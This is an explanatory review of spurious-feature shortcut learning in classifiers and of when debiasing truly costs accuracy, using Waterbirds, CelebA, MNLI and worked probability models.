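# Shared causes of spurious-feature failures, and whether debiasing must trade accuracy for robustness

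## What are spurious features, and how are accuracy and robustness measured?

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, but does not determine which properties of the photographs the model relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, grass predicts "cow" well, and a model that relies on grass will mislabel a cow on a beach.

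The grass is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The cow is the core feature, the property that determines the label or reliably indicates it. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious feature. Debiasing is any change to the data, training or model that aims to reduce reliance on spurious features.

Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the field's papers and found very few that used that definition. Researchers mostly ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. For example, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the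 other, yet a model could predict one from the other quite well. That correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but not by the definition above. Under the definition above, whether a feature is spurious also depends on where people will use the model.

The standard controlled example is Waterbirds, a dataset from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

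Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set. A rule that uses the background alone gets 95% of the images right. The other 5% ought to push the model towards the bird, since the background rule gets every one of them wrong. In a large network they push very little, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, offer an explanation. A network with enough parameters can fit the exceptions one at a time, through details peculiar to each image, which they call "memorizing". Many different solutions reach zero training error, and training tends to find those that memorise fewer examples. If the exceptions are rare and the background is a clearer signal than the bird, the cheapest solution is to use the background and memorise the exceptions. (Simplicity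 bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to rely on the simplest predictive feature, favours the background too.)

They tested this explanation on synthetic data with 3,000 training points. Making the model larger hurt accuracy on the worst group only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core one. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, making the model larger no longer hurt. Those experiments gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. Without that weighting, small models also did badly on the worst group in the real image datasets, so model size is only part of the explanation.

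### Three accuracies

A model's accuracy can depend on how much weight each group gets. Here, *A*<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on group *g*, and *p*<sub>g</sub> is that group's share of the training data.

- In-distribution accuracy is the sum of *p*<sub>g</sub> × *A*<sub>g</sub> over all groups. It is the expected score on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, where the background still predicts the bird.
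- Unbiased accuracy is the accuracy on test data where the spurious feature carries no information about the label. Giving every group equal weight achieves this, so with four groups it is the plain average of the four *A*<sub>g</sub>. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list it as the average of all group accuracies.
- Worst-group accuracy is the smallest *A*<sub>g</sub>.

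This example compares two invented models on 2,000 invented test images with the Waterbirds proportions. Model A relies on the background, and Model B mostly does not.

| Group | Images | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 931 (98%) | 874 (92%) |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 (40%) | 43 (86%) |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 (98%) | 874 (92%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 30 (60%) | 45 (90%) |
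| **In-distribution accuracy** | | **95.6%** | **91.8%** |
| **Unbiased accuracy** | | **74%** | **90%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **40%** | **86%** |

Model A classifies 1,912 of the 2,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 95.6%. Its unbiased accuracy is (98 + 40 + 98 + 60) / 4 = 74%, and its accuracy on waterbirds over land is only 40%, worse than chance. Real networks behave similarly. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with standard training and got 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% worst-group test accuracy, even though the network had fitted every group in the training set perfectly.

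Now suppose that Model B is Model A after debiasing. Debiasing then lowers in-distribution accuracy by 3.8 points but raises unbiased accuracy by 16, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which accuracy is reported. Ye and colleagues write of an "irreconcilable tradeoff" between worst-group and average performance, and the first question is which average they mean. The worry has a mathematical basis for in-distribution performance, because Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that learning a spurious correlation can improve it.

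Average accuracies in published tables may also weight the groups differently. The Waterbirds test set spreads each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. A plain average over that test set is therefore an unbiased accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the groups to their training proportions to recover an in-distribution figure, but later papers may not have. For example, *SAGE* (2026) lists 92.9% worst-group and 93.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds for last-layer retraining, a method that keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final classifier. That average is four points below the 97.3% for standard training, but the two figures are comparable only if they weight the groups the same way.

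Small groups also make results noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes the erratic scores of some debiasing methods to validation sets with only two examples per minority group, too few to choose between models.

The phrase "clean accuracy" causes even more confusion because it has at least three meanings. Sometimes it means accuracy on the ordinary test set, spurious features included. In work on image corruptions, such as *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021), it means accuracy on images without blur, noise or other distortion. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) call data clean when the spurious feature is uninformative, and Geirhos and colleagues also use "clean test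 data" for data without the shortcut. Model A's clean accuracy is 95.6% in the first two senses and 74% in the third. The strength of a claim of "no loss of clean accuracy" therefore depends on which meaning the paper uses.

### CelebA, MNLI and HANS

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to say whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with standard training.

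In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entails" whenever the words of the second sentence all appeared in the first. Their challenge set, HANS, includes many pairs where that rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS cases where word overlap and two narrower versions of the rule give the wrong answer, it scored between 4% and 16%, compared with 50% for chance.

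Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are a second spurious feature in MNLI because they correlate with the contradiction label. Sagawa and colleagues used negation to define their MNLI groups, so their worst-group accuracy and a HANS score measure reliance on different shortcuts.

Results on such datasets may not generalise well. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They checked whether standard training fails on some groups in each benchmark, whether methods score differently on it, and whether its results agree with those from benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three checks. MNLI with its negation groups failed the last, so rankings of methods on it are less trustworthy.

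The group framework has spread beyond classifiers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies it to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web and when to run code. During training, a particular text cue appeared with the factual questions, which usually required a search. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web for an answer it should have computed.

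### Two claims and how to test them

The first claim is that several of these failures share a cause earlier in the model's development, so correcting it would reduce them all. The best-known version comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who describe many of deep learning's problems as "different symptoms of the same underlying problem", namely shortcut learning. That description is hard to dispute, but failures that fit it can still have separate causes, and each would then need its own fix.

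Only an intervention can show whether several failures share a cause. Researchers have to change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed, and measure every failure before and after. The results support a shared cause if all the failures shrink, and count against it if one shrinks while the others stay the same or grow. Changing the cause in a second way also helps, because the first may have altered something else.

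Mummadi and colleagues tested whether relying on shape makes image networks more robust. These networks tend to rely more on texture than on shape. Earlier work had found that training on images repainted in the style of paintings made networks both more shape-reliant and more robust to noise and blur, and many people concluded that the reliance on shape caused the robustness. Mummadi and colleagues instead increased reliance on shape by training on edge maps, which keep outlines and discard texture. On 100 images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the number classified by shape rose from 11 to 46, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 64.7% to 62.0%. Training on the repainted images had produced less reliance on shape (34 of 100) but much higher accuracy on corrupted images (77.6%). So the robustness came from the variety of styles, and the reliance on shape was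 a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) similarly reports that as reliance on shape increased, robustness to changes of style usually rose and robustness to noise fell.

The second claim is that early correction raises both robustness and accuracy. Large gains on rare groups almost automatically raise unbiased accuracy, because it weights all groups equally. In-distribution accuracy therefore provides a more informative test. Evidence for the claim would be a model that beats an otherwise identical model with standard training on both in-distribution and worst-group accuracy. Applying the same correction later should also work less well; otherwise, the result would show that debiasing works but not that timing matters. A fall in in-distribution accuracy would count against the claim, as would a later correction that works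 equally well.

McCoy and colleagues found that the same addition to the training data could raise or lower accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set, depending on the model. They added 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to the MNLI training set and retrained four models. All four improved greatly on HANS, though one that ignores word order still failed many cases. On the MNLI test set, BERT rose from 84.1% to 84.4% and a second model gained as little, while the model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and the fourth fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

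### What "early" can mean

"Early" has four senses in this literature, and evidence about one is often no evidence about another.

It can refer to the data, which exist before training starts. Adding sentence pairs to MNLI is early in this sense.

Many methods look for the examples that break the spurious correlation early in training, during the first passes over the data, but someone then has to pick the right moment, usually with the help of group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) shows that these examples can still be detected at the end of training. The finished model has memorised them, and its predictions flip far more often on them than on other examples when the inputs are perturbed. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.3% with standard training, 80.8% after rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way, and 85.8% after rebalancing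 with the true group labels.

A third sense is position in the network, where early layers are those nearest the input. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained pairs of networks together. The networks in each pair shared some blocks of layers, while the remaining blocks learned from clean data in one network and from skewed data in the other. Shallow layers contributed to the damage mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deeper layers by losing the core one. No single block accounted for all the damage, so repairing one layer is unlikely to be enough.

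Finally, "early" can mean pretraining, the first stage of training on general data, before fine-tuning on a particular task. The senses can conflict even within one experiment, when an intervention acts on an early layer at a late stage of training. For example, Mummadi and colleagues pretrained on edge maps and then froze the first convolutional layer during fine-tuning, because this preserved more of the reliance on shape.

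## When must accuracy fall if a model ignores a spurious feature?

A model that ignores a spurious feature gives up information about the label, which may or may not lower its in-distribution accuracy. The background of a photograph does not improve accuracy if the bird is always recognisable, but it helps with birds that are hidden by reeds. The unavoidable loss is the difference in accuracy, on a stated test distribution, between the most accurate rule that uses every feature and the most accurate rule that uses only the core feature.

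### A model with two features

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. The core feature, the bird, indicates the correct label with probability *p*, and the spurious feature, the background, does so with probability *r*. Suppose also that the two features err independently given the label.

Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of a waterbird are 1 to 1. If the bird looks like a waterbird, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and if it looks like a landbird, the rule divides them by the same number. The background works the same way with *r*/(1 − *r*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

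ln(odds of a waterbird) = ± ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ± ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))

The most accurate rule adds the features' weights, with a plus sign for each feature that points to "waterbird" and a minus sign for each that points to "landbird", and predicts "waterbird" whenever the sum is positive. When the features disagree, the prediction follows the one with the larger weight. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) derives this rule for any number of spurious features and proves that logistic regression with unlimited data learns these weights, up to the scale of each feature.

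If *p* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.95, the bird's weight is 2.20 and the background's is 2.94, so the prediction follows the background when the two disagree. They disagree on 14% of images, with the background right on 9.5% and the bird right on 4.5%. Any method that ignores the background therefore loses at least five percentage points of in-distribution accuracy.

If *p* rises to 0.97, the bird's weight becomes 3.48, which is large enough that the best prediction always follows the bird, and ignoring the background loses no accuracy. The background still helps show how confident to be, because the prediction is correct 99.8% of the time when the background agrees with the bird and 63% of the time when it does not. Training usually rewards confidence that matches the chance of being right, as well as correct labels, so a trained model would still give the background some weight.

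A second spurious feature, such as a watermark that also matches the label 95% of the time, changes the answer again. Each spurious feature alone loses to the bird, but together they weigh 5.89 and outvote it. The most accurate rule is a majority vote of the three features. Its accuracy is the chance that at least two of them are right:

0.97 × 0.95² + 0.97 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95² ≈ 99.5%

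On unbiased data, each spurious feature is right half the time, and the same sum gives 0.97 × 0.25 + 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 73.5%.

| Features | Rule | In-distribution accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Accuracy where every spurious feature misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 0.90, one spurious 0.95 | Follow the spurious feature (best in distribution) | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| | Core only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
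| Core 0.97, one spurious 0.95 | Core only (best in distribution) | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Core 0.97, two spurious 0.95 | Majority vote (best in distribution) | 99.5% | 73.5% | 0% |
| | Core only | 97% | 97% | 97% |

With one spurious feature and balanced classes, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is *r* − *p* if *r* is larger than *p*, and zero otherwise. Several spurious features together can cause a loss that none would cause alone.

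Class imbalance can also create a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Alavi shows that unequal classes add a further term to the sum, the log odds of the label before seeing the image. If only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, that term is −1.32. With *p* = 0.97 and one spurious feature at 0.95, the best rule then predicts "waterbird" only if the bird and the background both indicate it. This rule scores 98.2% in distribution, against 97% for the core feature alone, but gets every waterbird on land wrong.

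How much the background helps also depends on the independence assumption. If blur obscures both the bird and the background in a photograph, the two features tend to fail on the same images, so the background corrects fewer of the mistakes a model would make using the bird alone.

### How large is the loss in trained networks?

Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, after adding four spurious features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time, while the animal alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. For these values, the additive rule gives a best possible in-distribution accuracy of 99.6%. Standard training reached 99.2%, but 0.0% on the worst group. When Alavi randomised all four features during training, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%, close to the 73% ceiling. Robustness here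 lowers in-distribution accuracy by roughly 26 points, and nearly all of that loss is unavoidable for this network and this data.

The result was very different for a pretrained network. Alavi built Waterbirds-style images and added a watermark as a second spurious feature. Standard training reached 98.9% accuracy in distribution and 66.5% on the worst group. Randomising the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In-distribution accuracy cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy, so it fell by at most 0.7 points. The value of *p* therefore depends on the network as well as the photographs, and a network that recognises the core feature better loses less accuracy when it ignores the spurious ones.

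A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead varied how often the spurious feature, colour, agreed with the label. The core feature was shape. As the agreement rose from 50% to 98%, the accuracy of a model trained in the standard way climbed towards 99% on the training data but fell to 14% on test data with the colours reversed. A predictor that used shape alone stayed near 85% on both.

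Nothing in the training data marks one feature as the core. Someone using the same images and labels to sort landscapes would call the bird spurious. Alavi proves that this ambiguity is complete in the two-feature model. For example, any classifier that is 80% accurate on images where only the bird indicates the right label is 20% accurate on images where only the background does. Debiasing therefore always needs information from outside the training distribution, such as group labels, edited images or a person's judgement of what the task is.

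The additive rule describes the best a model could do, but training may not find it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why models rely on spurious features even in easy tasks where the core feature would be enough.

### When is a measured loss a real trade-off?

Suppose that debiasing lowers a model's in-distribution accuracy from 96% to 95% and raises its unbiased accuracy from 60% to 90%. If the core feature matches the label 97% of the time and the only spurious feature matches it 95% of the time, a model can score 97% on both measures by using the core feature alone. In that case the debiasing method caused the one-point drop, since the data did not require it.

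A model is on the Pareto frontier if no available model is at least as good on both in-distribution and unbiased accuracy and better on one. A measured loss is a real trade-off only if the models before and after debiasing are both on the frontier. With one spurious feature and *p* = 0.97, the frontier is a single point, the core-only rule. With two spurious features, it is a straight line from the core-only rule (97% on both measures) to the majority vote (99.5% in-distribution and 73.5% unbiased). Choosing at random between the two rules reaches every point in between. Each point of in-distribution accuracy gained along that line lowers unbiased accuracy by about 9.5 points.

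Nobody knows where the frontier lies for real networks. A table of results can show that a loss of accuracy was avoidable if it includes a model that is better on both measures. It cannot show that a loss was unavoidable, because it covers only the models that somebody trained.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) examines how limited data further complicates the trade-off when there are two demographic groups. A lender, for example, may have to use one model for all applicants even though the link between their characteristics and default differs between groups. In the paper's main analysis, the model is a linear regression, each group's error is its expected squared error, and unfairness is the absolute difference between the two errors. A model is on the frontier if no other model lowers either group's error or the unfairness without raising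 another of these three quantities. Under mild conditions, minimising λ × (error of group 1) + (1 − λ) × (error of group 2) for each λ from 0 to 1 traces out the whole frontier. If the two groups had the same regression coefficients and equally noisy outcomes, a single model would be best for both and there would be no trade-off.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the true distribution. With only a finite sample, the fitted model misses the intended point on the frontier, and Fallah and colleagues bound the gap. If the designer already knows how the characteristics vary within each group, the gap comes only from noise in the estimated coefficients. If not, a second source of error adds to the gap, and it grows with the difference between the groups' coefficients. One group's error may also rise while the other's falls, even when the weighted total barely changes, so a model fitted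 with one set of weights may behave as if the designer had chosen another.

Their results also bear on which data to collect. When the groups are similar, the designer should sample more from the group that has more weight in the objective and more variable characteristics. When the groups are very different and the designer does not know how their characteristics vary, roughly equal samples are better. The most precise results are for linear regression, though the same mechanisms appear in an extension to logistic regression. These results do not transfer directly to a deep network on Waterbirds, but the concern about data collection still applies. Because there are so few training images of waterbirds on land, part of any measured loss may come from the shortage, and more images would reduce that part.

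### Representations forced to be independent of a group

Some debiasing methods not only make a model ignore the spurious feature but also force its representation, the internal features it uses to predict, to be statistically independent of the group. Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon proved a lower bound on the error of such models in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019).

The argument is short. Let the groups be the two backgrounds, and let *b*<sub>1</sub> be the share of waterbirds among images with water and *b*<sub>2</sub> their share among images with land. If the representation is independent of the background, the model must predict "waterbird" equally often on both, at some rate *q*. When the true share in a group is *b* and the predicted share is *q*, at least |*b* − *q*| of the predictions in that group are wrong. Adding the two groups gives

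error on water + error on land ≥ |*b*<sub>1</sub> − *q*| + |*b*<sub>2</sub> − *q*| ≥ |*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>|

If 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land are waterbirds, the error rates on the two backgrounds must add up to at least 90%. With equally many images of each background, accuracy cannot exceed 55%.

A rule that looks only at the bird, with *p* = 0.97, scores 97% on the same images. It ignores the background but fails the independence requirement, because it predicts "waterbird" for 92% of the images with water and 8% of those with land. These rates differ because waterbirds are more common on water in that data. The 42-point gap between 55% and 97% therefore comes from the independence requirement, not from ignoring the background.

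The bound disappears if waterbirds make up the same share of the data on both backgrounds, since *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are then equal. It also disappears if the method requires independence separately among waterbirds and among landbirds, a condition that the bird-only rule meets in the two-feature model. In fairness problems, people may want equal prediction rates even though the groups differ, and the bound is then the minimum accuracy they must give up.

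### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many models

Researchers can also look for a trade-off by training many models on one dataset and plotting their out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data from a different setting, such as another hospital or a later year) against their in-distribution accuracy. If higher in-distribution accuracy came mostly from spurious features that mislead models in the new setting, the plot would slope downwards.

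In the best-known results, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together. Miller and colleagues (2021) reported that the relationship is almost a straight line on many benchmarks when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line". In a large study, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found a clear line on only some datasets but never found a downward slope. They advised practitioners who want robustness to concentrate on in-distribution error.

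The two-feature model can produce either a rising or a falling line. If models all ignore the background but differ in how well they recognise birds, with *p* at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, each model scores the same on both kinds of data, so together they lie on a rising line. Models that recognise birds equally well but rely on the background to different degrees lie on a falling line, such as the one from 90% on both kinds of data to 95% on one and 50% on the other. A real collection of models varies in both ways, so the slope depends partly on which models the researchers trained.

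In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues looked for models that differ in the features they use. Their main dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from several hospitals, labelled as tumour or normal. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. They then trained 24,000 more last layers with a penalty that pushed layers trained side by side to respond to different features.

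Among models built on the same frozen network, out-of-distribution accuracy often rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell. With standard training alone, the decline covered a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy and was easy to miss, but it was obvious among the more varied models. Teney and colleagues also showed that the decline disappeared when they kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points instead formed a vertical line, with almost equal in-distribution accuracies and widely different out-of-distribution accuracies, a pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

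On five other datasets they trained ordinary models with several well-known methods and recorded every pass over the data. Four of the five showed an inverse relation to some extent:

- On Waterbirds and on a set of research abstracts from different years, the trade-off was clear both within and across methods.
- On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it was pronounced when they trained the whole network and minimal when they trained only the last layer.
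- On yearbook portraits from different decades, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- On hospital readmission records, the relation was mostly positive, and the best methods improved both accuracies.

These results show that the two accuracies don't always rise together, but not how often they diverge, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The loss may also be avoidable, since the best published methods on Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat all 25,000 models on both accuracies.

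### Label noise can reverse the relation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when models fit noisy labels, those that are more accurate on data like the training set can be less accurate once the spurious link weakens. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the model has to say whether a digit is below five and the digit's colour is a spurious feature. They flipped a share of the training labels at random and trained small networks of many widths until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on data with a much weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy on this data rose with accuracy on the original kind of data when there was little label noise, but fell as the other rose when there was more.

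They repeated the test on satellite images of five kinds of site, with the region of the world as the spurious feature. The region matched the label in 90% of the training images, and the out-of-distribution images came from a later period. They trained about 400 networks of different designs and sizes.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between the two accuracies |
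|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Yes | Positive |
| Added noise, with probability 0.5 | Yes | Inverse |
| Added noise, with probability 0.5 | No (early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks) | Positive, but weaker |

In these experiments, therefore, the spurious feature reversed the relation only when the labels were noisy and the network memorised the noise. Their explanation is that the core feature cannot account for a wrong label, so the network has to fit it with irrelevant features, which may change in new data. However, a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the satellite result does not show how much noise would reverse the relation in an ordinary dataset.

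More data may not help. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. However, the researchers chose the shift to oppose the trained model's own weights. As they turned it away from that direction, the two accuracies became positively related again. A natural change in the data may not resemble such an unfavourable shift.

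Label noise also matters in the two-feature model, even without memorisation. Suppose that 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, and that the spurious feature follows the recorded label, as a mark on an X-ray might follow the recorded diagnosis even when that diagnosis is wrong. A core feature that matches the true label 97% of the time matches the recorded label only 78% of the time. The spurious feature still matches the recorded label 95% of the time, so it is more accurate on a test set with the same noise. Against the true labels, the spurious feature is 77% accurate and the core feature 97%. Debiasing would therefore appear to lower accuracy by 17 points, but would raise it by 20 points if someone corrected the test labels.

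### What a rising line can hide

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would make a spurious feature harmful. They derive conditions under which a benchmark can reveal reliance on spurious features. Under those conditions, the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should disappear. They therefore treat this correlation, known as accuracy on the line, as a sign that a benchmark does not test for this reliance.

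A benchmark's average may also conceal harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal findings in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of test images with the lowest correlation. They found one of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, where the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better in distribution tended to do worse on these images.

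A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so they chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. The result also held when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The subsets with a negative correlation varied widely in size. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets containing less than a tenth of the images.

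The link to particular spurious features is weaker. Certain pleural conditions were more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% versus 61%), which suggests that the subset has some medical meaning but does not identify a shortcut. Using language models to describe the subsets of other datasets gave inconsistent results.

### Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy

Many researchers use accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution to choose among training runs and decide when to stop training. That works if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together. Where they diverge, it selects the models that rely most on spurious features. In Teney and colleagues' runs on Waterbirds and the research abstracts, the two accuracies peaked at different training passes, so stopping at the best in-distribution accuracy lost some out-of-distribution accuracy.

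The practice can also hide the trade-off from researchers who are looking for it. Teney and colleagues describe a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy and then reported no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. All of their models scored 98–99% in distribution, which left almost no variation to correlate.

Another approach is to predict out-of-distribution accuracy without labels for the new data, for example from how confident a model is or how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such predictors and found that they fail on datasets where the groups come from a strong spurious correlation, but do much better on groups without one. They are therefore least reliable where choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy is most dangerous.

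Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions. To evaluate a debiasing method, this means recording in-distribution and unbiased accuracy throughout training for both the standard and debiased models. Suppose the debiased model scores 95% in-distribution and 90% on the unbiased measure, while the final standard model scores 97% and 70%. Judged by these scores, the method looks worth the loss of two points of in-distribution accuracy. But if the standard model had scored 96% and 91% earlier in training, stopping then would have given better results on both measures and made the method unnecessary.

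## When does debiasing lose accuracy that it could have kept?

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features completely determine the answer. In that case, more data or a better method could have prevented the drop. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that such a drop happens in linear regression with fewer training examples than features.

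### How a redundant feature can help

In their simplest example, the target is *y* = 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + 2*z*<sub>2</sub>, where *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are core features. The spurious feature is *s* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + α*z*<sub>2</sub>, for some number α, so the core features fully determine it. The only training example has *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 0, which makes *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Because *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0, this example gives no information about the weight of *z*<sub>2</sub>.

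Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because research suggests that gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

- Without *s*, the minimum-norm weights are 2 on *z*<sub>1</sub> and 0 on *z*<sub>2</sub>. Their squares add up to 4.
- With *s*, they are 1 on *z*<sub>1</sub>, 0 on *z*<sub>2</sub> and 1 on *s*. Their squares add up to only 2.

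The model with *s* therefore predicts *z*<sub>1</sub> + *s* = 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + α*z*<sub>2</sub>. In effect, it gives *z*<sub>2</sub> a weight of α, while the model without *s* gives it a weight of 0. The true weight is 2, so removing *s* raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. If α = −2, removing *s* halves the error in that weight.

Removing a spurious feature can also help some groups and hurt others. Suppose a third core feature has a true weight of 2, and *s* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + 2*z*<sub>2</sub> − 2*z*<sub>3</sub>. With the training example [1, 0, 0], the model with *s* has effective weights of 2, 2 and −2. Its weight on *z*<sub>2</sub> is correct, but its weight on *z*<sub>3</sub> has the wrong sign. Removing *s* therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in *z*<sub>2</sub> and helps one whose members differ mainly in *z*<sub>3</sub>.

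The general condition has the same form. Let *w* be the weight on *s*, and let *a* and *b* be the parts of the target's and the spurious feature's true weights that lie in directions the training data never varied in. If Σ = E[*zz*<sup>T</sup>] describes how the core features vary in the test data, removing *s* raises the error exactly when *w* lies between 0 and

2 × (*b*<sup>T</sup>Σ*a*) / (*b*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b*)

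In the two-feature example, *w* = 1 and the bound is 4/α, which again gives the range from 0 to 4. The training data determine *w*, but the bound depends on directions they do not cover. Therefore, even if the data are balanced so that *s* and *y* are independent in both the training and the test data, removing *s* may raise or lower the error.

### Recovering the loss with unlabelled data

Khani and Liang then trained small networks on real data with few labels. In one experiment, the network predicted whether the person in a CelebA photograph wore lipstick. It was trained on 1,000 labelled photographs, with an extra input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%.

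They recovered most of the loss with robust self-training, which has three steps:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled data.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on both sets.

In the two-feature regression, an unlabelled example with *z*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 1 has *s* = α, so the original model labels it α. A new model that fits both examples without *s* must have weights of 2 and α. It makes the same predictions as the original model, including its mistakes if α is far from 2, but no longer depends on *s*.

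| CelebA group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| **In-distribution accuracy** | | **83.5%** | **82.5%** | **83.2%** |
| **Unbiased accuracy** | | **73.3%** | **77.6%** | **78.0%** |

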